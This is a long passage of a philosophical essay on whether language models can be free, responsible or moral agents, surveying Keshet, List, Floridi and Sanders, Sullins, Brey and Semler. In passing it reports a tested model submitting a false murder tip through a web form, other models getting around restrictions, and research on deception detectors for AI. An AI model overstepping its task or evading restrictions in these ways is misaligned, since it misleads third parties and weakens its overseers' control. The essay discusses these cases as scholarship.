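2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
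4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not fitting subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet thinks a language model never commits itself to a course of action by producing text, partly because of how models generate it. A man who lies to a friend has made such a commitment, and the friend can ask him to justify it. In Keshet's view, everything a model produces is instead like knocking a friend over during an epileptic seizure, which involves no such commitment.

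Suppose that a shop has given a customer £20 too much change and he asks a model what to do. The model has written "You should", and it now calculates a probability for every word that could come next. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Imagine that only four words have any chance:

| Next word | Probability | Probability at a lower "temperature" |
|---|---|---|
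| return | 70% | 93.3% |
| tell | 15% | 4.3% |
| ask | 10% | 1.9% |
| keep | 5% | 0.5% |

The program draws a random number between 0 and 100. A number up to 70 gives "return", one from 70 to 85 gives "tell", one from 85 to 95 gives "ask", and one above 95 gives "keep". If the number is 41, the program adds "return" to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next word. If the number is 97, it adds "keep", and the rest of the answer may well defend keeping the money.

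Engineers can adjust the odds. The last column shows the odds at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Keep" becomes about ten times rarer. Engineers can also make the program always choose the most likely word, in which case this customer will never see "keep".

Two customers with the same question could therefore get opposite advice, even though the system itself had not changed. Keshet concludes that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain but does not make it anyone's decision.

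He is right about that, but this proves less than his title suggests. When engineers remove the randomness, the model always answers "return", and Keshet does not think this makes the model any more or less responsible. The random draw is also only the last step, and a choice can come before it, just as someone who tosses a coin to decide between two charities has already chosen to give. Before the draw, the model had made "return" fourteen times as likely as "keep", and if anything in the system resembles weighing reasons, it happens at this earlier stage.

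Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and they may object to their first idea and drop that idea. Keshet replies that this reasoning comes from the same learned statistical patterns, and that a model picks between candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising reasons as reasons. He also stresses that training teaches a model to predict the next word of human text, but for most current models that is only the first stage. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers and is trained to make successful ones more likely. Success can mean that a program runs or that a calculation is correct, and neither is a fact about how people use words.

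A statistical description of a system does not rule out a description in terms of reasons. A neuroscientist could describe everything in a judge's brain as electrical signals without showing that the judge ignored the evidence. Keshet needs to show that language models do not act for reasons, but he mostly just asserts it.

### Owning a commitment

Keshet's argument about commitments is stronger. He points out that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but when a friend confronts them, they have to withdraw something or look foolish. A user can also confront a model, and it will often back down. But unless its developers have given it a lasting memory, it forgets the exchange and any promises it made when the conversation ends, which makes it poorly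 suited to making promises.

He also says that a model's output involves no self-reference or ownership, but experiments cast doubt on that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which researchers put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's reply. In the next turn, the model disowned the word as an accident. But when the researchers also planted a representation of bread in the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its own earlier states, not just reread the conversation.

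This ability is unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted concepts in large open-source models and found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify what it was. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that whether models disown text they did not write can depend on hidden formatting details. So Keshet's claim is too strong as it stands, but recognising one's own words is still much less than endorsing them.

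### The intentional stance and free will

Daniel Dennett offered a way to attribute intentions without first settling where their meaning comes from. To predict a chess opponent's next move, one can assume that she wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what she would sensibly do. Dennett called this the intentional stance and held that anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict this way is an intentional system. Keshet answers that the stance explains how observers predict a system but cannot show that the system's supposed beliefs mean anything to it.

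The stance also works less well for language models than for people or animals. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), it is often helpful, but changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

List takes a middle position. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of physical theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The evidence is good only when treating the system as an agent explains it clearly better than any alternative. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, but a mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler, so List would not call the thermostat an agent. He says the same of a simple chess computer.

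On his account, a being has free will if it meets three conditions. The false tip shows how these conditions might apply to an AI system.

*Intentional agency* is the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about. It is hard to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form without saying that it represented the page as a place to send tips and had the goal of completing a task. A list of every calculation would be accurate but would explain little. Critics reply that models only reproduce statistical patterns in their training text. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that an accurate picture of the world may be very useful for predicting text, so training might produce something that plays the role of belief. Whether it has done so is largely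 an empirical question.

*Alternative possibilities* means that a being could do more than one thing. This looks impossible for a computer because, random draws aside, its exact state fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The model's task, its instructions and the contents of the page leave it open whether the model submits the form or leaves it blank, even if the state of every circuit does not. He thinks the higher-level description is the relevant one for agents, including human beings, whose brains may be deterministic too. A sceptic will say that both options seem open only because the description leaves out detail, just as a coin in mid-air has two possible outcomes if one ignores its speed and spin. List can answer that treating the coin as an agent does not help to explain how it lands. Even if that answer fails, the objection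 applies equally to people.

*Causal control* requires that the being's intentions make the difference to what it does. It would not have acted without the intention, and it would have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances. When a committee member votes by raising her arm, her intention to vote yes passes this test better than any exact pattern of firing neurons, because many slightly different patterns would also have raised her arm. Engineers could investigate the model's causes in the same ordinary way, by repeating the episode with a page stating that nobody reads the submissions. If the model still sent its tip, a goal of misleading detectives probably did not make the difference, and a goal of completing the task might have. That result would support Anthropic's tentative view that the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

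Some people object that AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it is awake. He does not claim that any current system has free will. He also doubts that free will is enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but people do not hold them morally responsible.

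Keshet and List disagree less about determinism than one might expect. Keshet says his view is consistent with compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Almost 60% of philosophers accepted compatibilism in a recent survey. Most compatibilists care about whether an agent responds to reasons. Keshet thinks language models do not respond to reasons, but a compatibilist who thinks they do has no further reason to deny that they can choose.

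### Whether current systems are autonomous

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which swims towards food and away from poison, constantly adjusting its behaviour to stay alive. They say these systems work within rigid limits that their makers programmed and cannot adapt to new contexts. In their view, AI systems are even further from full autonomy, which requires a being to set its own goals, choose from a decent range of options, and examine and revise its own values. A man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his water now or later has too few options to direct his own life.

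The claim about adapting is much less plausible now. As of late 2026, AI agents can work on a programming task for many hours, read the error messages when something fails, and try another approach. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented its own tasks for unfamiliar webpages, and other Anthropic models found ways around restrictions. Such systems also have more control over what happens than a chatbot that only gives advice. This control bears on the argument in *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024), which doubted that AI systems could be responsible, partly because a system may represent moral judgements well without being able to act on them.

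The claim that AI systems lack full autonomy has held up better. People asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks, so even its freedom to choose them was part of an assignment. A model can criticise the values its developers gave it, but it usually cannot retrain itself in response.

The bacterium is a strange standard, however, because it did not choose to value survival. Natural selection gave it that goal. If the goal is still the bacterium's own, a goal that an AI system gets from training might be the system's own too, unless it matters that a designer put it there. Formosa and colleagues think it does matter. They compare AI systems to people who grow up under severe oppression, absorb their oppressors' values and never become able to question them.

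### The design objection

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot could not be responsible even if it had every capacity a moral agent needs, because engineers would have given it its character. Developers already try to shape the character of AI systems. Anthropic, for example, trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values it intends them to have.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) tests the objection against well-known cases about free will. In one, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working academic who loves her work, while Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean has scientists secretly alter Beth's mind until her values match Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and wholeheartedly approves of her new life, but many people feel that her devotion, unlike Ann's, is not really her own.

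An AI system trained from scratch has no earlier self to override, so Mele's other case is closer to its situation. In it, the goddess Diana assembles a human embryo atom by atom, knowing that the resulting man, Ernie, will carefully decide thirty years later to do exactly what she wants. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, so that he will one day commit a murder. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible, and sees no reason why it should matter whether the scientists intervened forty years or a few seconds before the crime.

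Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson accept that people like these can be responsible, because they think responsibility depends on what a person is like now, however he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer would excuse someone whose mind scientists had altered in adulthood, but not the Plum they programmed from the start, because that Plum has only ever had one way of reasoning. Fischer's view suggests that an AI system could be responsible for acting on the values of its original training, but perhaps not if its developers later overrode those values.

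Gudmunsen is less permissive, arguing that people are not responsible for an action whose causal source is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor with the strongest and most dependable link to the action. Parents influence their children, but genes, chance and the children's own reasoning account for much of what they later do, so upbringing does not usually remove responsibility. A child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth may be an exception. Designers choose both what an AI system is for and how it works, so Gudmunsen concludes that no existing AI system can be responsible, though one that evolved might be.

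Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would be autonomous if walking through a freak electrical field had altered her mind in exactly the same way, since no other agent would be involved. This is odd, because she would have the same new values and would have lost the same old ones. The scientists' involvement adds someone else to blame, but blaming them does not obviously make Beth less to blame for what she does next.

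It is also unclear whether developers are the causal source of most of what a language model does. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals, and nobody at the company wanted a false tip about a murder. This does not settle the matter, because Gudmunsen counts unintended effects as well as intended ones. Still, unlike Diana, the company cannot predict what its model will do on a random webpage.

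*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Claude's constitution as a kind of moral education. It differs in real ways from bringing up a child. A child has a temperament before her parents teach her anything, can resist them, and will meet people who think her parents are wrong. A company can also retrain a model until it gets something closer to what it wanted, whereas parents cannot discard a disappointing child and start again. But these are differences of degree, and some parents try hard to reduce them.

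The philosopher Chomanski has considered artificial servants whose makers program them to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. This is troubling because the makers leave the servants almost no chance of wanting any other life, even if they can reflect on their desires. Giving the servants values is not itself the problem, since every child gets values from somebody. A designer who takes away a system's ability to question and change its values undermines its responsibility, but another designer might try to build that ability in.

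## The case that morally significant behaviour is enough

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to avoid questions about consciousness, intentions and free will. They defended a "mind-less morality", in which an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, whatever goes on inside it. If they are right, Claude Haiku 4.5 could be a moral agent, and the false tip could be a bad act of its own, even if the model felt and intended nothing.

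### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders imagine overhearing three people talk about something. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but the spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car. They describe it differently without contradicting one another, because each is interested in different features.

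Each of them uses a different level of abstraction, which Floridi and Sanders define as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of the feature it represents, such as the number of previous owners. One level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all the other's observables and more. A buyer who asked both Anne's questions and Ben's would use a lower level than either.

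Floridi and Sanders think that some questions have no answer until someone specifies a level of abstraction. They admire how Alan Turing dealt with machine intelligence. He chose a level, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do to pass as intelligent there, without defining intelligence. They propose to treat agency the same way.

### Matchboxes that learn

At a given level, a system's state consists of the values of its observables at that moment, and its transition rules determine how it moves from one state to another. If an agent were just anything that has effects, an earthquake would be an agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

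- **Interactivity.** The system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without anything outside it prompting the change.
- **Adaptability.** The system's interactions can change its transition rules, so that it seems to learn from experience.

A hospital thermostat that turns up the heating when patients get cold is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. One that could also revise its own standards for when to turn on the heating would be an agent. Its autonomy would be of a much weaker kind than the self-governance that Véliz requires.

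Whether a system meets the criteria can depend on the level of abstraction. Menace, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes, learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position it may face and contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator throws away the beads drawn during the game. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the same colours, and after enough games Menace never loses.

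Suppose a box contains two green beads and two red ones, and Menace plays green and loses. The operator removes a green bead, so the chance of playing green in that position falls from a half to a third. Someone who watches many games without seeing the boxes will conclude that Menace's rule for choosing moves has changed. At this level, Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions will find that the rule was always to draw a bead at random and throw it away after a loss. Only the number of beads has changed, and at this lower level that number is part of Menace's state, so Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

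Floridi and Sanders accept both verdicts, and they say the same about a program that filters unwanted email. A user who sees only which messages arrive and which get through sees an agent that learns her preferences, while a programmer who reads the code sees a fixed procedure for updating a list. Similarly, a language model often changes how it works when a user corrects it halfway through a task, but an engineer can describe this as the same fixed calculation applied to a longer text.

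### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of such actions. They ask the reader to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to their patients, make decisions without prompting, and change their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the viewer cannot tell which is which. They conclude that anyone in the viewer's position should count both as moral agents.

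To judge whether an agent is good or evil, they propose a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns a number. People set an upper limit on that number, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if it always stays within the tolerance and evil if it ever exceeds it.

For the email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter that makes 12 mistakes in 2,000 messages (0.6%) is good, and one that makes 30 (1.5%) is evil. In earlier work, Floridi and Sanders counted a filter as bad if it made any mistakes, so both of these filters would have been bad.

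The calculation is less objective than it looks. Floridi and Sanders say that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance, but people must also decide what to count. Under a simple percentage, deleting a letter from a cancer clinic counts as no worse than letting through an advertisement for watches. More strangely, they suggest that the program in a commercial game based on Menace would behave unethically if it kept losing after a reasonable period of learning, because an opponent that is too easy to beat might make the game fail on the market. But that sounds like a defect in the product rather than a moral failing.

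### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders consider several objections to calling such systems moral agents. One is that programs have no goals, but they reply that engineers can easily add some. They answer the objection that programs are not free by saying that an adaptable program could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. This answer assumes that a program can choose, and Keshet and List disagree about whether it can.

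They take more seriously the objection that nobody can hold a program responsible. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but they distinguish responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father or marry his mother, and did both without knowing it. In their view, he was accountable for these evils but not responsible. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog.

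By "accountability", Floridi and Sanders mean only that the evil came from this agent and that people may do something about the agent. The word is confusing because most people use it to mean having to answer for what one has done, which a dog cannot do. Floridi and Sanders suggest three measures of increasing severity: monitoring and modifying the program, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. These measures are ways to prevent further harm, not punishments, and antivirus software already does much the same to infected files.

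The distinction is useful in practice. Large teams write software, often using parts that other people wrote, and the software may change after release. A search for the one guilty person might therefore never end, and people may be tempted to blame whoever is nearest. Floridi and Sanders would let people correct the program without first settling who is to blame. Anthropic did something similar when it shut down the test that had produced the false tip.

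They also want to hold programs to ethical standards. They look at sixteen rules from the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and find only one that might be unreasonable to apply to a program, the duty to improve public understanding. But another rule is to be honest, which takes more than making true statements. A man who tries to deceive his wife about where he was, but misremembers and accidentally tells her the truth, has not been honest. If a program has no intentions, it can satisfy a rule about accuracy, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy a rule about honesty.

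### Robots and guide dogs

The philosopher John Sullins builds on this theory but asks more of a moral agent. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets three conditions:

1. The robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. Sullins means this in the engineer's sense, so a remotely controlled drone fails.
2. People can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or intention to do good or harm.
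3. Its behaviour makes sense only on the assumption that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot nurse might meet this condition if people could not explain what it did without saying that it believed it had a duty to its patients.

Sullins argues that a robot's intentions and beliefs need only be apparent, because nobody can prove that humans have intentions in the strongest sense either, and it would be unfair to demand this of robots. He makes a similar argument about freedom. Selmer Bringsjord built a robot called PERI that either holds on to a globe or drops it, and concluded that PERI is not a moral agent because it does only what people programmed it to do. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's decisions too.

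Sullins compares robots to guide dogs to show that a robot can be more than a tool. He thinks a guide dog can be called a technology, because people have bred dogs for their own purposes for thousands of years. Yet people praise both the trainer and the dog for the good the dog does. Sullins thinks the dog deserves some of this praise and may even have "some meagre moral responsibilities".

But people praise dogs for several reasons, including to reward them and to show affection, and neither of these requires the dog to have acted morally. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, suggests that dogs playing in a park may be agents of some sort and may follow tacit rules, but that these are not moral rules. A guide dog that stops at a busy road follows a rule that protects its owner, without having to grasp that her life matters. Sullins himself says that the owners and operators of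 guard dogs bear most of the blame for what the dogs do, and he would treat less capable robots the same way.

### Moral agents or sources of harm

Floridi and Sanders's definition seems to include too much. When a bacterial infection becomes resistant to antibiotics, the bacteria and the patient's body act on each other, the colony changes without outside prompting, and over several weeks the treatment changes how the colony responds to drugs. At that level of description, the infection is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and it causes great suffering, so it counts as an evil moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, since they are willing to count animals and organisations as moral agents, but then "evil" means little more than "harmful". Sullins can avoid this result because doctors can explain what bacteria do without ascribing ill will to them.

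An octopus's arm presents a different problem. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, points out that about three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm itself determines where it bends when bringing food to the mouth, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm meets all three criteria but is not an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus does. He thinks AI systems, too, make sense only in relation to the people and organisations that use them.

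The comparison is an effective objection to the three criteria, but it does not show that AI systems are like arms. Much of what a junior accountant does also makes sense only as part of what her firm is doing, and she is still an agent. She has beliefs and aims of her own, which the arm presumably lacks. Floridi and Sanders hoped to avoid the question of whether AI systems have them.

Correcting a system also doesn't require calling it a moral agent. When a car's brakes fail, engineers inspect the model, the manufacturer recalls it, and the owner may scrap the car, all without deciding that the car did evil. Floridi and Sanders's definition does not separate doing wrong from causing pain, though a five-year-old who hits her brother has arguably done something wrong, not just caused pain. Semler's distinction between beings that can do wrong and beings that people can sensibly blame therefore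 doesn't help them, even if they say that they are describing the first kind.

### Who chooses the level

If agency depends on the level of abstraction, it matters who chooses the level. Floridi and Sanders argue that some levels are better than others. Observers can compare levels by how informative and coherent the resulting descriptions are, how well they fit the data, and whether they suit the purpose. A level that leaves out the code is appropriate for an ordinary user because she is not allowed to see the code.

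Oddly, this implies that a company could make its email filter a moral agent, from the public's point of view, by keeping the code secret, and end its moral agency by publishing the code. Moral agency does not usually depend on whether others can see how the agent works inside, since a man is still a moral agent when a surgeon opens his skull.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, imagine a program that decides what to do by consulting a table it cannot modify. They argue that the program is clearly different from a human being at the designer's level, and that the user's level hides this important difference. They conclude that the program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

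A defender of Floridi and Sanders can reply that human beings also look like mechanisms at a low enough level. This is true, so finding a mechanism does not rule out agency. List's test is a better way to decide whether a system is an agent. A system passes if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Menace fails, whether or not anyone has opened the boxes, because counting beads explains its behaviour well. A language model might pass. But the test involves ascribing beliefs and desires to the system, so anyone who adopts it has given up on mindless morality.

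The choice also has political effects. Timaite and Castelle (*Agents Without Agency*, 2025) hold that whether something counts as an agent emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, since this can shift blame from the developers to the model. Floridi and Sanders do not intend this, and on their theory, calling a program accountable does not make its developers any less responsible. But a press release that called the program "accountable" might give readers the opposite impression.

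### Brey's moral factors

Philip Brey thinks we can recognise the moral importance of technology without calling any of it an agent. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), he judges a concept by whether it draws attention to important things without hiding others. Floridi and Sanders drop moral responsibility from the traditional concept of a moral agent. Brey objects that this hides something people care about, because they want one another to defend their actions and to accept praise or blame for them.

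Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump that makes drivers slow down is a positive, intentional factor in road safety, because somebody put it there for that purpose. A pothole with the same effect is a positive but accidental factor. Oil that someone deliberately spilled on the road is a negative, intentional factor. Brey calls the study of how people and things jointly produce such outcomes structural ethics. Its aim is to redesign the whole arrangement, while individual ethics continues to judge the people in it.

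In the Philadelphia case, the negative factors include the model, the instructions that did not prohibit submitting forms, and the monitoring that took two months to find the tip. The police safeguards were a positive factor. An investigator could use this list to prevent another false tip, and then ask which people were responsible for each item. This approach does not require calling an email filter evil, and it achieves most of what Floridi and Sanders wanted.

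Brey's approach is less satisfying for systems that are very unlike speed bumps. One of his reasons for keeping the traditional concept is that people can only build, alter or remove a speed bump, whereas they can argue with one another. People now argue with language models every day, and sometimes change what the models do. Brey did foresee a middle category of "quasi-moral agents", which can make moral decisions, explain them and accept feedback. He argues that they are not full moral agents, because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He relies on Johnson and Himma here, so his conclusion about advanced AI depends on whether their arguments succeed.

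### What cannot be observed

Floridi and Sanders would reply that the traditional criteria for moral agency are unusable because nobody can observe another being's intentions directly. Sullins agrees, and Coeckelbergh also argues that a being's performance counts morally, not its intentional states.

The reply is weaker than it seems, because people often find evidence of intentions even though they can't observe them directly. The method of abstraction allows an observer to include that evidence. Floridi and Sanders could have chosen a level of abstraction that included what H had written to a friend the night before the patient died. They left such evidence out because they wanted a theory that did not need it.

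Floridi has since made stronger claims about what AI systems lack. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". This claim needs evidence about inner states, which the 2004 theory was meant to do without by setting aside questions about the mind.

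Evidence about intentions matters for deciding what to fix as well as whom to blame. Suppose the nurse with the mislabelled vial kills her patient, and another nurse gives a patient the same injection out of spite. Their movements look the same on camera, and Floridi and Sanders would call both nurses accountable. But the hospital needs to know why each nurse gave the injection, because it should change its supplier in the first case and call the police in the second. Similarly, the right fix after the false tip depends on what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

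## The case for responsible agents without experience

Floridi and Sanders allowed machines to count as moral agents by lowering the standard. Semler keeps the standard high and requires a moral agent to have a mind of some kind, denying only that the mind has to feel anything.

Semler imagines computer scientists who hire philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot almost any capacity, but they cannot make it conscious. She argues that they could still succeed. She examines the capacities most likely to require consciousness (action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and concludes that none of them requires it.

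Many philosophers accept that people can act well or badly without conscious thought. A man who sees a child drowning may jump into the water before thinking about it, and he still deserves praise. But although he exercises his moral agency without conscious thought in this case, he has been conscious for most of his life. Semler makes the more controversial claim that a being could have the capacity for moral agency without ever being conscious.

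### Action

Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Wanting and deciding often come with feelings, so one might think that a robot without feelings could not want or decide anything.

Semler answers with ordinary cases. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having the belief does not feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Ambre intends to raise her arm. Her arm may feel heavy, but that feeling is separate from her intention, which is more like a plan.

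Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, and that a cause is distinct from its effect. This is a good answer for the pleasure of finally getting the marker, but a less good one for the pleasure of looking forward to it, which comes earlier and could be part of wanting it.

A more basic worry is that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. Matthew Baddorf argues that only phenomenally conscious things have minds. He draws on a research programme that traces the "aboutness" of mental states to experience. Someone who holds this view can agree that Kaitlyn's belief has no feeling of its own, but say it is about Switzerland only because of its links to her experiences. A robot without experiences would then have no beliefs at all, and Semler's examples cannot show otherwise. However, the view is not popular. Sebastián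 and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, note that most theorists explain representation by causes, functions or structure, and are willing to attribute it to artificial systems.

### Moral concepts

A toddler who snatches a toy is acting, but Semler does not count him as a moral agent, because he lacks moral concepts. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which may take more than producing the right word. Someone who can think dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules, such as not hitting classmates, from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school.

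Nobody needs a particular feeling to understand subtraction or democracy, but understanding pain seems to require having felt it. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, from the third-person concept that people use when they think about someone else's pain. Her robot would have only the third-person concept. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations, just as someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough.

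Semler's reply to Rodogno is similar. Rodogno compared a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a colour detector. The woman can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and Semler thinks that denying her a concept of red sets the bar too high. Semler also mentions Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler says they take it for granted that she already had the concept. This needs a small qualification, because one well-known reply to Jackson is that Mary gains a new, experience-based concept of red. But that reply allows that she already had an ordinary concept of red, which is enough for Semler's argument.

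The weakest claim about the robot's knowledge of pain is that it knows causing pain is bad. An opponent will say the robot knows that people call pain bad, but not what is bad about it. Semler treats this as an objection about understanding and discusses it separately.

### Responding to moral reasons

Aleks is choosing between a short way home that would injure a bystander and a long way that would hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reason against the short way, he must notice that someone would get hurt, count this against taking it, and let it guide his choice. He must also be someone who would choose differently if the reasons were different.

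Semler thinks a robot could do all of this without feeling anything. It could learn of an injury from a description, or from activity in someone's nervous system. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for those reasons, it has acted for a moral reason. Praise meant to make the robot happy would be pointless, but she says the robot would still be praiseworthy.

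Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, and that feelings help them notice what matters and act quickly. But people can also reason their way to a decision when they feel nothing, and sometimes they have to act against their feelings. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers because they would not get frightened or frustrated. This is only a conjecture, but emotions can also make people respond worse to moral reasons.

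The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can program moral judgement because nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules. Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of building machines, not with their lack of consciousness. The reply is stronger now that developers train language models largely on examples instead of writing rules for everything the models do.

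Véliz's case here depends on her account of action. If the robot really wants to do what is right, it seems to be acting for a moral reason. But Véliz thinks a being without feelings cannot value anything, and she would say the robot's "want" is just another instruction.

### Moral understanding

Someone could respond to moral reasons by looking them up in a rulebook, without understanding why they matter. Semler borrows an account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities. Suppose a clerk wrongly read a customer's private letters. A woman who understands why this was wrong can follow someone else's explanation and can explain it in her own words. If she knows that the letters were private, she can conclude that reading them was wrong. If she knows only that it was wrong, she can give the right explanation. She can also draw the conclusion and give the explanation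 in a similar case, such as a nurse looking up a neighbour's medical records.

These abilities involve reasoning, and none of them obviously requires feeling. But many people think one cannot understand why cruelty is wrong without knowing from experience what suffering is like. Semler replies that moral understanding always goes beyond a person's own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that another person's being one matters morally. Cillian may understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal himself. Mel does not learn what depression is like from being sad now and then, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed she did. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

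But everyone in these examples has felt something. Véliz requires only some sense of pleasure and pain, and people may understand that octopuses can suffer because they know what it is for something to feel bad. The octopus example shows that one can understand that causing a pain is wrong without knowing what that particular pain is like, but not that a being that has never felt anything could understand this too.

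Semler admits that this part of her argument is speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why people shouldn't hold a zombie responsible for harming someone if it knows that it acted wrongly, can say why, and offers to compensate the victim, even though it doesn't know what harm feels like. She thinks anyone who wouldn't hold it responsible must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how a little experience of pain could make the difference.

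### Motivation and the "true sense" of moral agency

Even if the robot has all these capacities, one might doubt that it would be motivated to act morally. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the version of psychological egoism on which people always act to get as much pleasure as they can. Kantians go further and think that a person can do her duty whatever she feels. An unfeeling agent could also want other people to do well. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying its own desires would bring it no pleasure.

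This is a better answer to egoists than to Véliz. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her son isn't trying to feel good, but she runs because she loves him, and her love is arguably a feeling. Egoism is false, but it doesn't follow that she could love him without feeling anything.

Another objection is that Semler's robot is less than a true moral agent. She replies that it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and that her opponents must explain why only conscious actions should count. If only those counted, she argues, many things people do without conscious thought would not count either. Her opponents can use her own distinction between capacity and exercise to reply that a moral agent must be a conscious being, even if not every one of its actions must be conscious.

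Semler accepts that people who define responsibility in terms of emotions will reject her account. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think a moral agent must be conscious, not to have proved that consciousness is unnecessary. That claim is fair, because she has shown that people conclude too quickly that a machine that feels nothing cannot do wrong.

She also does not claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent. In her view, cash machines and simple chatbots are not. Some current systems use moral concepts accurately, but she does not say they possess those concepts. She expects the capacities to be hard to build, especially without consciousness, which supports them in people.

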